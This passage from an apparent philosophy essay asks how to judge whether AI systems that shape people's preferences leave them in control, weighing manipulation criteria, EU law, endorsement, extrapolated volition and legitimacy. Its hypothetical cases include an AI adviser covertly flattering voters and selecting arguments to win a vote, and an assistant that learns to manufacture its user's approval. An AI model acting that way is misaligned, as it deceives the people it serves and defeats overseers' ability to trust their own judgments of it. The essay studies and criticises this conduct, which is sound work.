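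Comparing averages could miss the adviser's influence altogether. In the 400 towns where a coin determined the adviser's aim, half chose A and half chose B. If researchers had withheld the adviser from 40 of those towns, 20 starting with a majority for each plan, half of the 40 would also have chosen A and half B. The average effect would be zero, although the adviser had decided the result in the other 360. To detect its influence, researchers would need to record which plan each town favored at the start. They would then see that none of the 40 had changed sides, compared with half of the 360.

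A control group could provide the probabilities for the rule that judges outcomes by what people would have wanted without the AI. It would be less useful for the veto rule, which also depends on the views people would hold if they had changed in ways that nobody in the group did. And if the adviser moved 150 votes, comparing against the control group would give the same figure whether the adviser flattered people or warned them about a flood.

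## Can independence be defined by the kind of influence used?

The kind of influence used can only partly define independence. Comparison with a control group can't distinguish flattery from a flood warning, but looking at how an AI changes what people want can. However, this approach usually examines one person's dealings with one system, and an AI adviser could treat every voter honestly and still decide a vote by choosing which true arguments the whole town hears.

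A want could be defined as independent of an AI system unless the system produced it by manipulation. But manipulation has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible definitions using four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Other definitions rely on deception or on bypassing a person's reasoning.

### Lies, hidden aims and shortcuts

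Deceiving someone means trying to give them a belief you think is false. An adviser that invents traffic figures to win votes for plan B is deceiving the town. An adviser could also deceive people with true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent plane crashes. But an AI can manipulate people without giving them any false beliefs. A recommender might draw someone into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they've already put time into.

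Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. This criterion handles Nora's case well, since she didn't know that the adviser was choosing its compliments to win her vote. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. However, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. The criterion can also be too broad. Hardly anyone knows how a recommender works, so nearly every recommendation is covert in some sense. Asking people whether a system changed them doesn't reliably show whether it did, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

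An AI bypasses someone's reasoning if it changes what they want without giving them anything to assess. An image shown too briefly to notice would do this, and a well-timed compliment might too. But graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs also work largely without giving smokers new information, and few people would call them manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether all influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is manipulation. If it isn't, we need another way to distinguish the warning pictures from the compliment.

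Ruling out only harmful influence would not protect people's control over their decisions. It would allow a tutoring system that chooses maths exercises to change what students believe. The system has an incentive to do this, but it is also supposed to, and the students benefit. However, one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. By that standard, the adviser did nothing wrong if it tricked the town into choosing the better plan. This may be acceptable in a theory of welfare, but the town has still lost control of the decision. Judging harm, like appealing to what Lukes calls real interests, also requires someone to say what is good for people.

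### Can something without intentions manipulate?

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, as with the adviser rated on residents' satisfaction. Developers can look for incentives before they release a system, so this criterion is useful for prevention. But it would miss a language model that learned to manipulate people by imitating characters in novels, since manipulation might not have raised the model's reward.

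Most philosophical accounts of manipulation between people require intent. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, explains why with a story about Alice, who has been scrolling through photos of her friends at parties and feels that her own life is dull. Her friend Brandon happens to message her then to suggest a concert, and she agrees without thinking it through. Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know what state she was in. In another version, the social media platform's algorithm shows her an advert for the concert because it has learned that people like her click on such adverts after seeing such photos. That looks much more like manipulation, but it is hard to find anyone who intended it. Graff considers three candidates:

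- **The company.** Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and companies control their public statements so carefully that those are poor evidence of what they intend.
- **Its employees.** Perhaps none of them foresaw the result.
- **The algorithm.** Whether algorithms have intentions is even more controversial.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a weaker kind of intent that doesn't require a mind. A system intends something if we can understand it as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective. One sign is that it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose stories about young families stop working on Nora, and the adviser switches to compliments, then to traffic figures, always in favour of plan B. In this sense, it intends to win her over. If it kept telling the same stories whether or not they worked, that would be a habit rather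 than intent. Researchers could run this test on simulated voters, but there is no agreement on how much adaptation should count as intent.

Manipulation can also be defined without intent. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises an argument that a behaviour is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's reasoning and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. The second condition excludes cases like Daniel's. He is three months sober when he sees a stranger who resembles the former partner he used to drink with, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face bypasses his reasoning, but the stranger doesn't look that way because of its effect on Daniel. By contrast, an algorithm that learns to show people extremist videos does so because the videos keep them watching. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* also concludes that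 technology can manipulate people without having intentions, but it holds that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour.

Graff objects that we often can't explain why a neural network produced a particular output. This makes the definition harder to apply but doesn't show that it is wrong. Watching whether the adviser changes tactics would provide some of the missing evidence. For questions of control, dropping intent seems right, because voters can lose control of a result that nobody intended.

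### A right to one's own reasons

Graff prefers not to rely on the concept of manipulation. On his *autonomy risk view*, online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and whoever is responsible could refrain from it. He compares this to a landlord exposing tenants to asbestos. We can know that the landlord put them at undue risk without proving that a particular tenant became ill or that the landlord meant any harm.

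Graff sets two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act for good reasons, and those reasons must fit their own commitments and plans. The second condition explains how an AI can wrong someone even by giving them a good reason. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. The concert is a good reason to go out, and one evening makes little difference. But if the algorithm detects her insecurity night after night and offers her something sociable each time, she may spend the year doing things she had some reason to do and never learn French. Eventually she may stop thinking of herself as curious about languages.

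This would explain what was wrong with the adviser's early conversations with Nora, which drew her away from her commitment to old things. It is also a practical standard for regulators, because a company can estimate risks across all its users without knowing each person's plans. But Graff allows people's commitments to change as they gain experience, and by polling day plan B fits what Nora cares about. His account still gives grounds to object to how the adviser changed her commitments if it relied on bad reasons or passing moods, but much weaker grounds if it used good arguments.

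Graff doesn't offer a clear-cut test for individual cases, and he presents his examples as illustrations, not as proof that platforms have these effects. One way he thinks social media could weaken autonomy is by lowering self-esteem, but he admits that the research on self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive.

### Choosing among true arguments

Suppose there are ten good arguments for each plan, and most residents have time to hear six. The adviser tells them five for B and one for A. Every argument is true and clearly explained, and the adviser says it has left some out. It hasn't deceived anyone or bypassed anyone's reasoning.

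Requiring three arguments for each side wouldn't solve the problem. There are 120 ways to choose three arguments from ten, so there are $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ balanced selections. One of them combines the three strongest arguments for B with the three weakest for A.

The philosopher Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator doesn't choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. This definition covers some of these cases. For example, an adviser that picks six arguments because they will win votes for B is manipulative, even though all six are true.

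But another adviser might sincerely try to pick the six most important arguments. Equally careful advisers would make somewhat different choices, because people reasonably disagree about whether an orchard matters more than a shorter drive to work. If the whole town uses one adviser, that adviser's judgement about what matters could decide the vote. A teacher makes the same kind of choice for a class of thirty, and this is usually harmless because other classes have other teachers. The adviser may treat each resident as well as the teacher treats each pupil, so a criterion based only on individual conversations will not distinguish the adviser from the teacher.

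### Several sources and room to object

One solution is to also require *plurality*, meaning that no single source can change which outcome wins. In the original story, the adviser moved a net 150 of the town's 1,000 voters from A to B. If only half the town had used it, with the same average effect, it would have moved 75, and A would have won by 525 votes to 475. About two-thirds of the town would have had to use the adviser for it to change the result, assuming that the other residents' sources had no net effect.

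Two advisers with the same training and the same leaning are effectively one source, so counting sources isn't enough. Agreement isn't always a bad sign, because if a site floods, every competent surveyor should say so. The test is whether the sources would have said something different if the site had been dry. Surveyors who had each inspected it would have, but advisers that had all learned to favour plan B might have given the same advice anyway.

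The town also needs *room to contest* what the adviser says. People who disagree should be able to find out which arguments it has been using and get the ones it left out to the same voters before the election. A right to publish those arguments does little if voters hear about the plans only through the adviser. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, which could coerce people who depend on them by hiding some of their options. For this, the adviser might have to pass on its critics' objections. The critics might also need their own AI, since even elite debaters were less persuasive than an AI.

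Both conditions are worth adding, but they describe the town's circumstances rather than the kind of influence the adviser uses. Nobody could check them by reading transcripts of the adviser's conversations. They also protect the town's decision better than they protect Nora, who may still talk to only one adviser.

### Asking people how they want to be changed

We could ask people which kinds of influence they accept instead of imposing a definition. In their 2022 paper, Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference that would help. A *meta-preference* is a want about one's own wants, of the kind Frankfurt described. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences are formed. For example, someone might be happy for an AI to change her mind with evidence but not by exploiting her loneliness. They also distinguish preference change in general from permissible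 change and from manipulation, and argue that a good result doesn't always justify the method.

This approach respects differences between people. According to many theories, people really want whatever they would want if they were calm and fully informed. Franklin and colleagues reply that some people may feel their true preferences emerge at emotional moments, so even the choice of ideal conditions depends on meta-preferences. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

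Companies could start by asking users simple questions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. They acknowledge that Meta may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers.

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how an AI may change people, which they also call meta-preferences:

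- **Inner coherence:** the AI must limit conflict between someone's urges, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of a chosen period, the person must not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the AI must not move someone's preferences too far from where they would have been under a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI must not, on average, increase the factual errors behind people's preferences.
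- **Empowerment:** when the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran chose these constraints themselves and say that other choices are possible. An AI could therefore follow all five and still change someone in a way that person had asked it not to.

Most of the constraints are also vulnerable to the influence they are meant to limit. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's preferences at the end of the period, which the AI has helped to shape, so Nora's case would satisfy it. An adviser could preserve inner coherence by changing her values along with her wants. Epistemic integrity rules out lies, but six well-chosen true arguments could satisfy it.

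Bounded influence is harder to get around because it uses an outside comparison. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ the AI's plan and $\pi_0$ the baseline plan. With $d$ as a measure of distance, the constraint limits the total

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

Here the baseline runs from the start, whereas Harms's lasted only a minute, so slow drift accumulates. If the adviser lowers Nora's chance of wanting plan A by one percentage point a day for 90 days, the daily gaps from the baseline total 4,095 points. If the adviser spreads the same change evenly over 180 days, they total 8,145, so going slowly no longer helps the adviser.

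However, the formula compares averages, so, like a control group, it could miss an adviser whose aim depends on a coin toss. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this, but developers would still have to choose a baseline.

An AI can also shape people's preferences about how their preferences change. After months of compliments, Nora might decide that charm is a good reason to trust an adviser. People could protect themselves by setting general rules in advance. If Nora had said "don't flatter me" before anyone proposed the two plans, the adviser's aim for plan B couldn't have produced her rule. But such rules could bind people even when they have good reason to abandon them, so people would need a way to revise them without the adviser's help.

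### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these criteria. According to the July 2026 text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold. The system must aim to distort people's behaviour, or actually distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

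The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human meant to deceive anyone. The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but must include an explanation of the AI system's objectives and how it works. An adviser that leans towards plan B because of an accident in training might not meet that condition, since its makers may not know that it leans that way. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that personalised adverts are not inherently manipulative under the guidelines.

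The ban would probably not cover the town's adviser anyway. Its compliments to Nora might count as a manipulative technique, but it would be hard to show that building homes in place of an orchard did her or anyone else significant harm.

In 2023, Franklin and colleagues proposed extending Article 5 to cover preferences as well as behaviour. They worried that an AI could distort what someone wants now but change their behaviour only much later, when the link would be hard to see. They also recommended a broad definition of subliminal techniques that covers cases where people are probably unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their values and beliefs.

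Lawmakers have not adopted their proposal, which responded to a draft from June 2023. The July 2026 text still refers to behaviour and decisions. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had little experience of applying it. The rules for enforcing the bans were not due to apply until August 2026. Lawmakers did add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. These were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

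Adding preferences to Article 5 would close a gap, but the rule would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that a system used manipulation to change what someone wanted and that significant harm followed, perhaps years later. The proposal defines preferences to include any mental process that makes someone like or dislike something, so almost any recommender affects them. The rule's reach would therefore depend largely on how courts interpreted "manipulative" and "significant harm".

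Companies can adopt stricter rules. A rule like OpenAI's commitment to block releases over sycophancy could stop an adviser from flattering Nora without requiring proof that she was harmed. But neither that commitment nor Article 5's ban on manipulation limits how many voters can get their arguments from the same system.

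## Should success be judged by endorsement or legitimacy instead?

Endorsement and legitimacy are useful standards for judging the transition to advanced AI, but neither can simply replace control, because an AI that shapes what people want can usually also shape what they approve of and whose power they accept. *Endorsement* means people's approval of an outcome, or of the way their wants changed. *Legitimacy* means that a decision or a change of wants resulted from a process people have good reason to accept.

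Endorsement and legitimacy both look attractive as standards because independence is so hard to define. If people are glad about how things turned out, or if the process was fair, perhaps nobody needs to work out which of their wants came from an AI.

### Reasons to give up control

People sometimes have good reasons to give up control. Two neighbours who can't agree on their boundary might ask an arbitrator to decide and promise to accept the result. The fence will then go where the arbitrator says, whatever either of them later wants. Someone who leaves the garden to a gardener can still step in, but these neighbours gave up that option deliberately, because an arbitrator whom either could overrule couldn't settle the dispute. Two countries that share a river might let an AI divide the water for the same reason. On the counterfactual account, they would have lost control of the water, but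 the arrangement might still be a success.

People's wants will also change regardless of what anyone does about AI. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys showing that values differ between generations, and research showing that people value meaningful relationships more as they get older. They consider it implausible to try to prevent AI from influencing preferences at all. So anyone who wants people to stay in control has to specify which people, and at what point in their lives.

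In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Few people today would want the voters of 1800 to have decided the matter permanently.

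This is a good argument against letting today's wants govern the future, but a weaker one against control, because each generation could control what happens in its own time. Nothing in the example suggests that Americans in 2000 should have had less say over the America they lived in. The arbitrator case is more of a challenge, because the people in it give up control over their own affairs and may be right to do so.

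### Approval before and after

If approval replaces control, we need to know when to ask for it. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

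Relying only on a person's approval beforehand would lock in their current values. People often reject in advance what they would later have good reason to welcome, as the abolitionists might have done.

Approval given afterwards draws on experience. A man who moved abroad reluctantly and now loves it there knows something he didn't know before he left. But relying on later approval rewards an AI for changing people before they judge it, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

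The more often an AI can manufacture approval for bad changes, the weaker approval is as evidence that a change was good. Suppose half of the changes an AI makes to people's wants are good for them and half are bad, and that 95% of people approve of a good change a year later. The table shows what we can learn from someone's verdict, depending on how often the AI can get people to approve of a bad change.

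| Share of people who approve of a bad change | Chance that the change was good, if the person approves | Chance that the change was bad, if the person disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 89% |
| 80% | 54% | 80% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

If the AI can win approval for bad changes as often as for good ones, people's verdicts are no evidence of whether a change was good. If the AI is somewhat less skilled, approval is weak evidence that a change was good, but disapproval is informative. Developers should therefore take regret seriously even when most users are happy.

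Kanwal and Tran's "reflective endorsement" is a form of later approval. They mention requiring approval throughout a period as an alternative. That would help in Nora's case if the period began early enough, since she would have objected at first. But it would also block any good change that people dislike at first, such as giving up smoking.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another option is to ask what people would approve of under ideal conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* is the best-known proposal of this kind for AI. He presented it as what a powerful AI should do if researchers knew how to make it do whatever they chose.

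Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred picks box A because he thinks the diamond is in there, but it is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, while his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want if they:

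- knew more;
- thought faster;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had "grown up farther together", so that the AI also models how they would influence one another.

It would act only where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it more cautious. *Spread* means the AI can't predict what someone would want. *Muddle* means that their wishes conflict, as with a man who won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

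Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that people's wiser selves can easily stop a mistake but not easily impose something nobody today understands. Yudkowsky was unsure whether these rules belonged in the first version of the system. He meant that version mainly as a starting point for working out what process humanity would prefer, and it would shut down if humanity turned out not to want anything of the kind.

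This standard is harder to cheat than later approval, because flattering the real Nora doesn't directly change what an ideally informed Nora would think. The ideally informed Nora would also know everything in the adviser's log. But the AI has to extrapolate from an actual mind. If it starts from Nora as she is on polling day, she already cares more about new homes than old trees, and knowing more might not change that. The adviser's influence would be harmless only if the old Nora and the new one would want the same things after enough reflection.

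The idea is also easy to abuse. Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He says that in everyday life, people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. An adviser would be making the same claim as the politician if it defended its campaign for plan B by saying that the town would want B on reflection.

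Yudkowsky proposed extrapolation but wanted humankind to remain in charge of its own destiny. He expected people's direct votes to take over once their decisions were closer to their volitions.

### Reflection can lead to different places

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for you if an idealised version of you would value it. This view helps explain how people can be mistaken about what to value, but it works only if we can say which idealised version counts. Carlsmith doubts that ideal reflection leads to a single set of values.

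The version with full information would need more than a human brain, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and can explain the appeal only by vaguely comparing it to abstract jazz. It warns him that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether he is talking to a wiser self or to an alien that happens to have developed from him.

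The order in which someone learns things may also affect what they end up valuing. He describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who finds out that it would convert her too might regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her the truth. If ideal reflection includes the book, she becomes an egoist, and if it doesn't, she may remain an altruist. Anyone who decides what ideal reflection includes therefore partly decides what she will value.

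We could let people choose the procedure themselves. But they may be torn between several procedures, and some would choose one that permanently locks in their present errors. Asking what they would choose once idealised is circular, because idealising them already requires a procedure. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could sincerely describe the brainwashing as "seeing the light", since it taught them to value paperclips. Carlsmith's objection is that this kind of self-ratification is too easy to achieve.

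Yudkowsky had accepted a version of this difficulty. He thought different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own criterion. This would be acceptable to him as long as the result was a nice place to live. He wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices it hasn't made.

Carlsmith also thinks his possible idealised selves may agree on some things even if they don't fully converge. Few of them, for example, would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If he is right, reflective endorsement can help rule out terrible futures, but it probably won't decide between an orchard and new homes. An AI could therefore influence what people want in many ways that some ideal version of them would still approve.

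### Judging the process of change

Legitimacy concerns how a change happened, so we can judge it without deciding whether the old Nora or the new one has better values. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), the first in a series of essays on AI and value change, argues that people's values are malleable. The series then argues that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't.

Suppose a man finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He goes to concerts and listens carefully for weeks, and comes to love it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz, and the cult uses drugs and psychological pressure until she loves it too. Only the man's change seems legitimate. On Ammann's account, the main difference is that the man directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time.

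Some cases are less clear. A recommender might show someone so many videos about jazz that they become obsessed with it. They had never suspected that jazz was worth exploring, and commercial incentives shaped what they saw, but nobody coerced them and they could have closed the app. Nora could also have stopped using the adviser on any day of the campaign, but she didn't know its aim, so she had no idea there was anything to stop.

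An AI can also do wrong by preventing change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Most tests of independence apply only to wants that an AI has produced, so an assistant that kept steering the man away from jazz because he had once called it boring would pass them.

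Requiring that people be able to stop has drawbacks. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could refuse or reverse the change. It is also hard to reconcile with changes that work only if people can't turn back. For example, someone might choose an addiction clinic because it won't let patients leave in the first week.

A *consent* theory handles the clinic better. Under such a theory, a change or arrangement is legitimate if people agreed to it beforehand, understood it and were free to refuse. The town could vote to adopt the adviser after learning how it influences people. But someone who agrees to a change of values can't fully know what it will be like to hold the new ones. Also, residents who voted against the adviser, or were children at the time, never agreed to it.

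*Deliberative* theories, such as that of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, base legitimacy on open argument. Roughly, a rule is legitimate if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. These theories allow for people changing one another's minds, which fits the fact that nobody forms their wants alone. They are less helpful if most residents get their arguments from the same adviser, because people at a public meeting would then mostly repeat what the adviser told them.

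### When a power produces its own acceptance

Basing legitimacy on acceptance raises a problem that the philosopher Bernard Williams described for states in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He starts from the need for order and safety. A tyrant can provide order through terror, but then people need protection from the tyrant. So a state that claims authority over people, and not merely power, has to offer each of them a justification other than its own power.

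People's acceptance of what the state tells them isn't enough either, because a state can use its power to drill them into accepting it. Williams therefore proposes the *critical theory principle*, under which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. His easy case is a dominated group that has come to accept its position because of a false theory about race or gender. It is easy to see why the people who benefit from the theory believe it.

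Williams's principle describes the problem of self-ratifying control in terms of legitimacy. A power violates the principle when it makes itself acceptable by determining what people accept. If 90% of the town accepts the adviser's role in planning, but the adviser spent two years persuading them that nobody else could be trusted, their acceptance is no evidence that the role is legitimate.

Williams recognized that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" a power. A state that teaches children how its courts work will produce some acceptance of the courts, and much of that acceptance seems good. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes a more precise version from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. If you learn that somebody's power is the *sole* reason you accept a moral claim, you have no reason to go on accepting it. Pupils who understand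 how the courts work have that knowledge as another reason to accept them.

This suggests asking Nora, after she has read the log, whether she has a reason for wanting plan B that doesn't depend on the adviser's power. She does if she can point out that young families in the town have nowhere to live, and has checked this without the adviser. If she can say only that she likes the person she has become, she may not have such a reason.

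Aytac argues that the principle rules out too much. Some people accept their state's authority because its power over others is part of their social identity. They might be proud of belonging to a strong nation. The state's power has produced their acceptance, so it doesn't count under the principle, even though nobody coerced or indoctrinated them. Aytac would limit the principle to cases in which rulers really dominate the people who accept their rule.

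That limit may suit states, but it would make the principle much less useful for AI. The town's adviser has no police and nobody has to use it, so a principle that covers only coercion doesn't apply to it. To cover the adviser, we have to extend the principle from coercive power to the power to persuade. That makes the word "produced" even harder to interpret, because good arguments also produce acceptance. To tell good arguments from manipulation, we would need criteria for manipulation, and those are disputed too.

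### Four futures for the town

The standards give different verdicts on four ways the town might develop over the next 20 years:

- **Open persuasion by rival AIs.** Several companies' advisers argue for different plans, say openly which plan they favour, and answer one another's arguments. Most residents hear more than one of them before each vote.
- **One covert adviser.** Nearly everyone uses the same adviser. It secretly aims for particular plans and can usually get a majority for them. The votes are honest.
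- **Wants frozen as they are today.** An AI learns what residents want now and gives it to them. It also steers them away from anything that might change their minds.
- **Informed handover to a trusted AI.** After a long public debate with good independent advice, residents vote to let an AI make all planning decisions. They bind themselves not to take the power back.

| Future | Control | Later endorsement | Reflective endorsement | Legitimacy |
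|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion by rival AIs | Good | Fairly good | Probably good | Good |
| One covert adviser | Poor, despite honest votes | Good | Unclear | Poor |
| Wants frozen as they are today | Mixed | Good | Probably poor | Poor |
| Informed handover to a trusted AI | Good until the handover, then poor | Probably good | Good if the AI deserves the trust | Good at first, then weaker |

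Later endorsement is the least useful standard. The covert adviser and the AI that freezes people's wants do better on it than the rival AIs, whose open disputes leave some residents knowing they lost. A government that surveyed residents every year and chose the future with the happiest answers would probably avoid the future that does best by the other standards.

The frozen town gets a mixed grade for control. Outcomes follow what residents want, and they wanted those things before the AI started, but they can't come to want anything else. If they would have learned something important in those 20 years, they would probably object to the arrangement on reflection. It is also illegitimate on Ammann's account because the AI has prevented legitimate change, even though it hasn't given anyone a new want.

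The handover should trouble defenders of control because the residents gave up control knowingly, for reasons they could explain, and may benefit from it. But the arrangement becomes less legitimate over time. After 20 years, many residents will have been too young to vote on it, and much of what they know about the AI may have come from the AI itself. Williams treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, which suits this case better than a single verdict. The arrangement would have remained more legitimate, and the residents would have had virtual control, if they had kept the right to take the power back and independent sources to help them decide whether to do so.

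### Does legitimacy still need independence?

Legitimacy also requires independence, but less than control seemed to require. The town only has to make sure that the residents' acceptance of the adviser doesn't come from the adviser, without finding out whether each resident would have held the same view of orchards without it. Residents could vote every five years on whether to keep the adviser, after a campaign in which other people and other systems provided the information about its record. Residents who had never used it could also say how it looked to them.

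This is an improvement, because one decision is easier to protect than everything people want. But it works only while people have other sources to consult and have learned elsewhere how to judge advisers.

Whether legitimacy can replace control depends on the theory of legitimacy. It can't on Pettit's theory, because a state is legitimate only if its citizens share equally in controlling it. Williams requires less. He thinks it would be silly to call every non-liberal state of the past illegitimate, since many offered justifications that made sense to their subjects. But he also thinks only liberal governments can offer such a justification now, partly because people have seen through the old ones. Those people would presumably also want an AI's authority to rest on something they could check.

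### Using several standards at once

An AI trained to meet only one standard will tend to find the easiest way to meet it, which may be to change the people who judge it. Adding other standards makes this harder, but only if they rely on different evidence. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ will pass all three. But 20% will still pass if all three tests miss the same changes, for example because the same flattery works on each.

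It would do little good to ask Nora whether she approves of plan B, whether she approves of how she came to want it, and whether it fits her values, because the adviser could have shaped all three answers. It would be better to combine her answers with a check on whether the town's votes change when the adviser's aim changes, and with a record of the adviser's conduct kept by someone other than the adviser.

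Kanwal and Tran would apply their five constraints together and set stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A map app could need only simple checks, while an adviser that talks to a whole town for years would need much stronger ones. They admit that some of these choices are moral. For example, limiting an AI's influence protects people from manipulation, but it may leave someone with an addiction they would be glad to lose.

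The standards will sometimes conflict, and requiring an AI to pass all of them would rule out even the arbitrator, since the neighbours no longer control where the fence goes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer to what is best for people whose preferences change. But they note that people help one another in acceptable ways without one, and they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could do the same.

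If people knowingly gave up control through a fair process, that process can justify the loss, at least until a new generation has reason to reopen the question. Later approval can't make up for an unfair process in the same way, because whoever ran the process may have caused people to approve. The handover is therefore easier to defend than the covert adviser, even if the residents of both towns are equally happy 20 years later.
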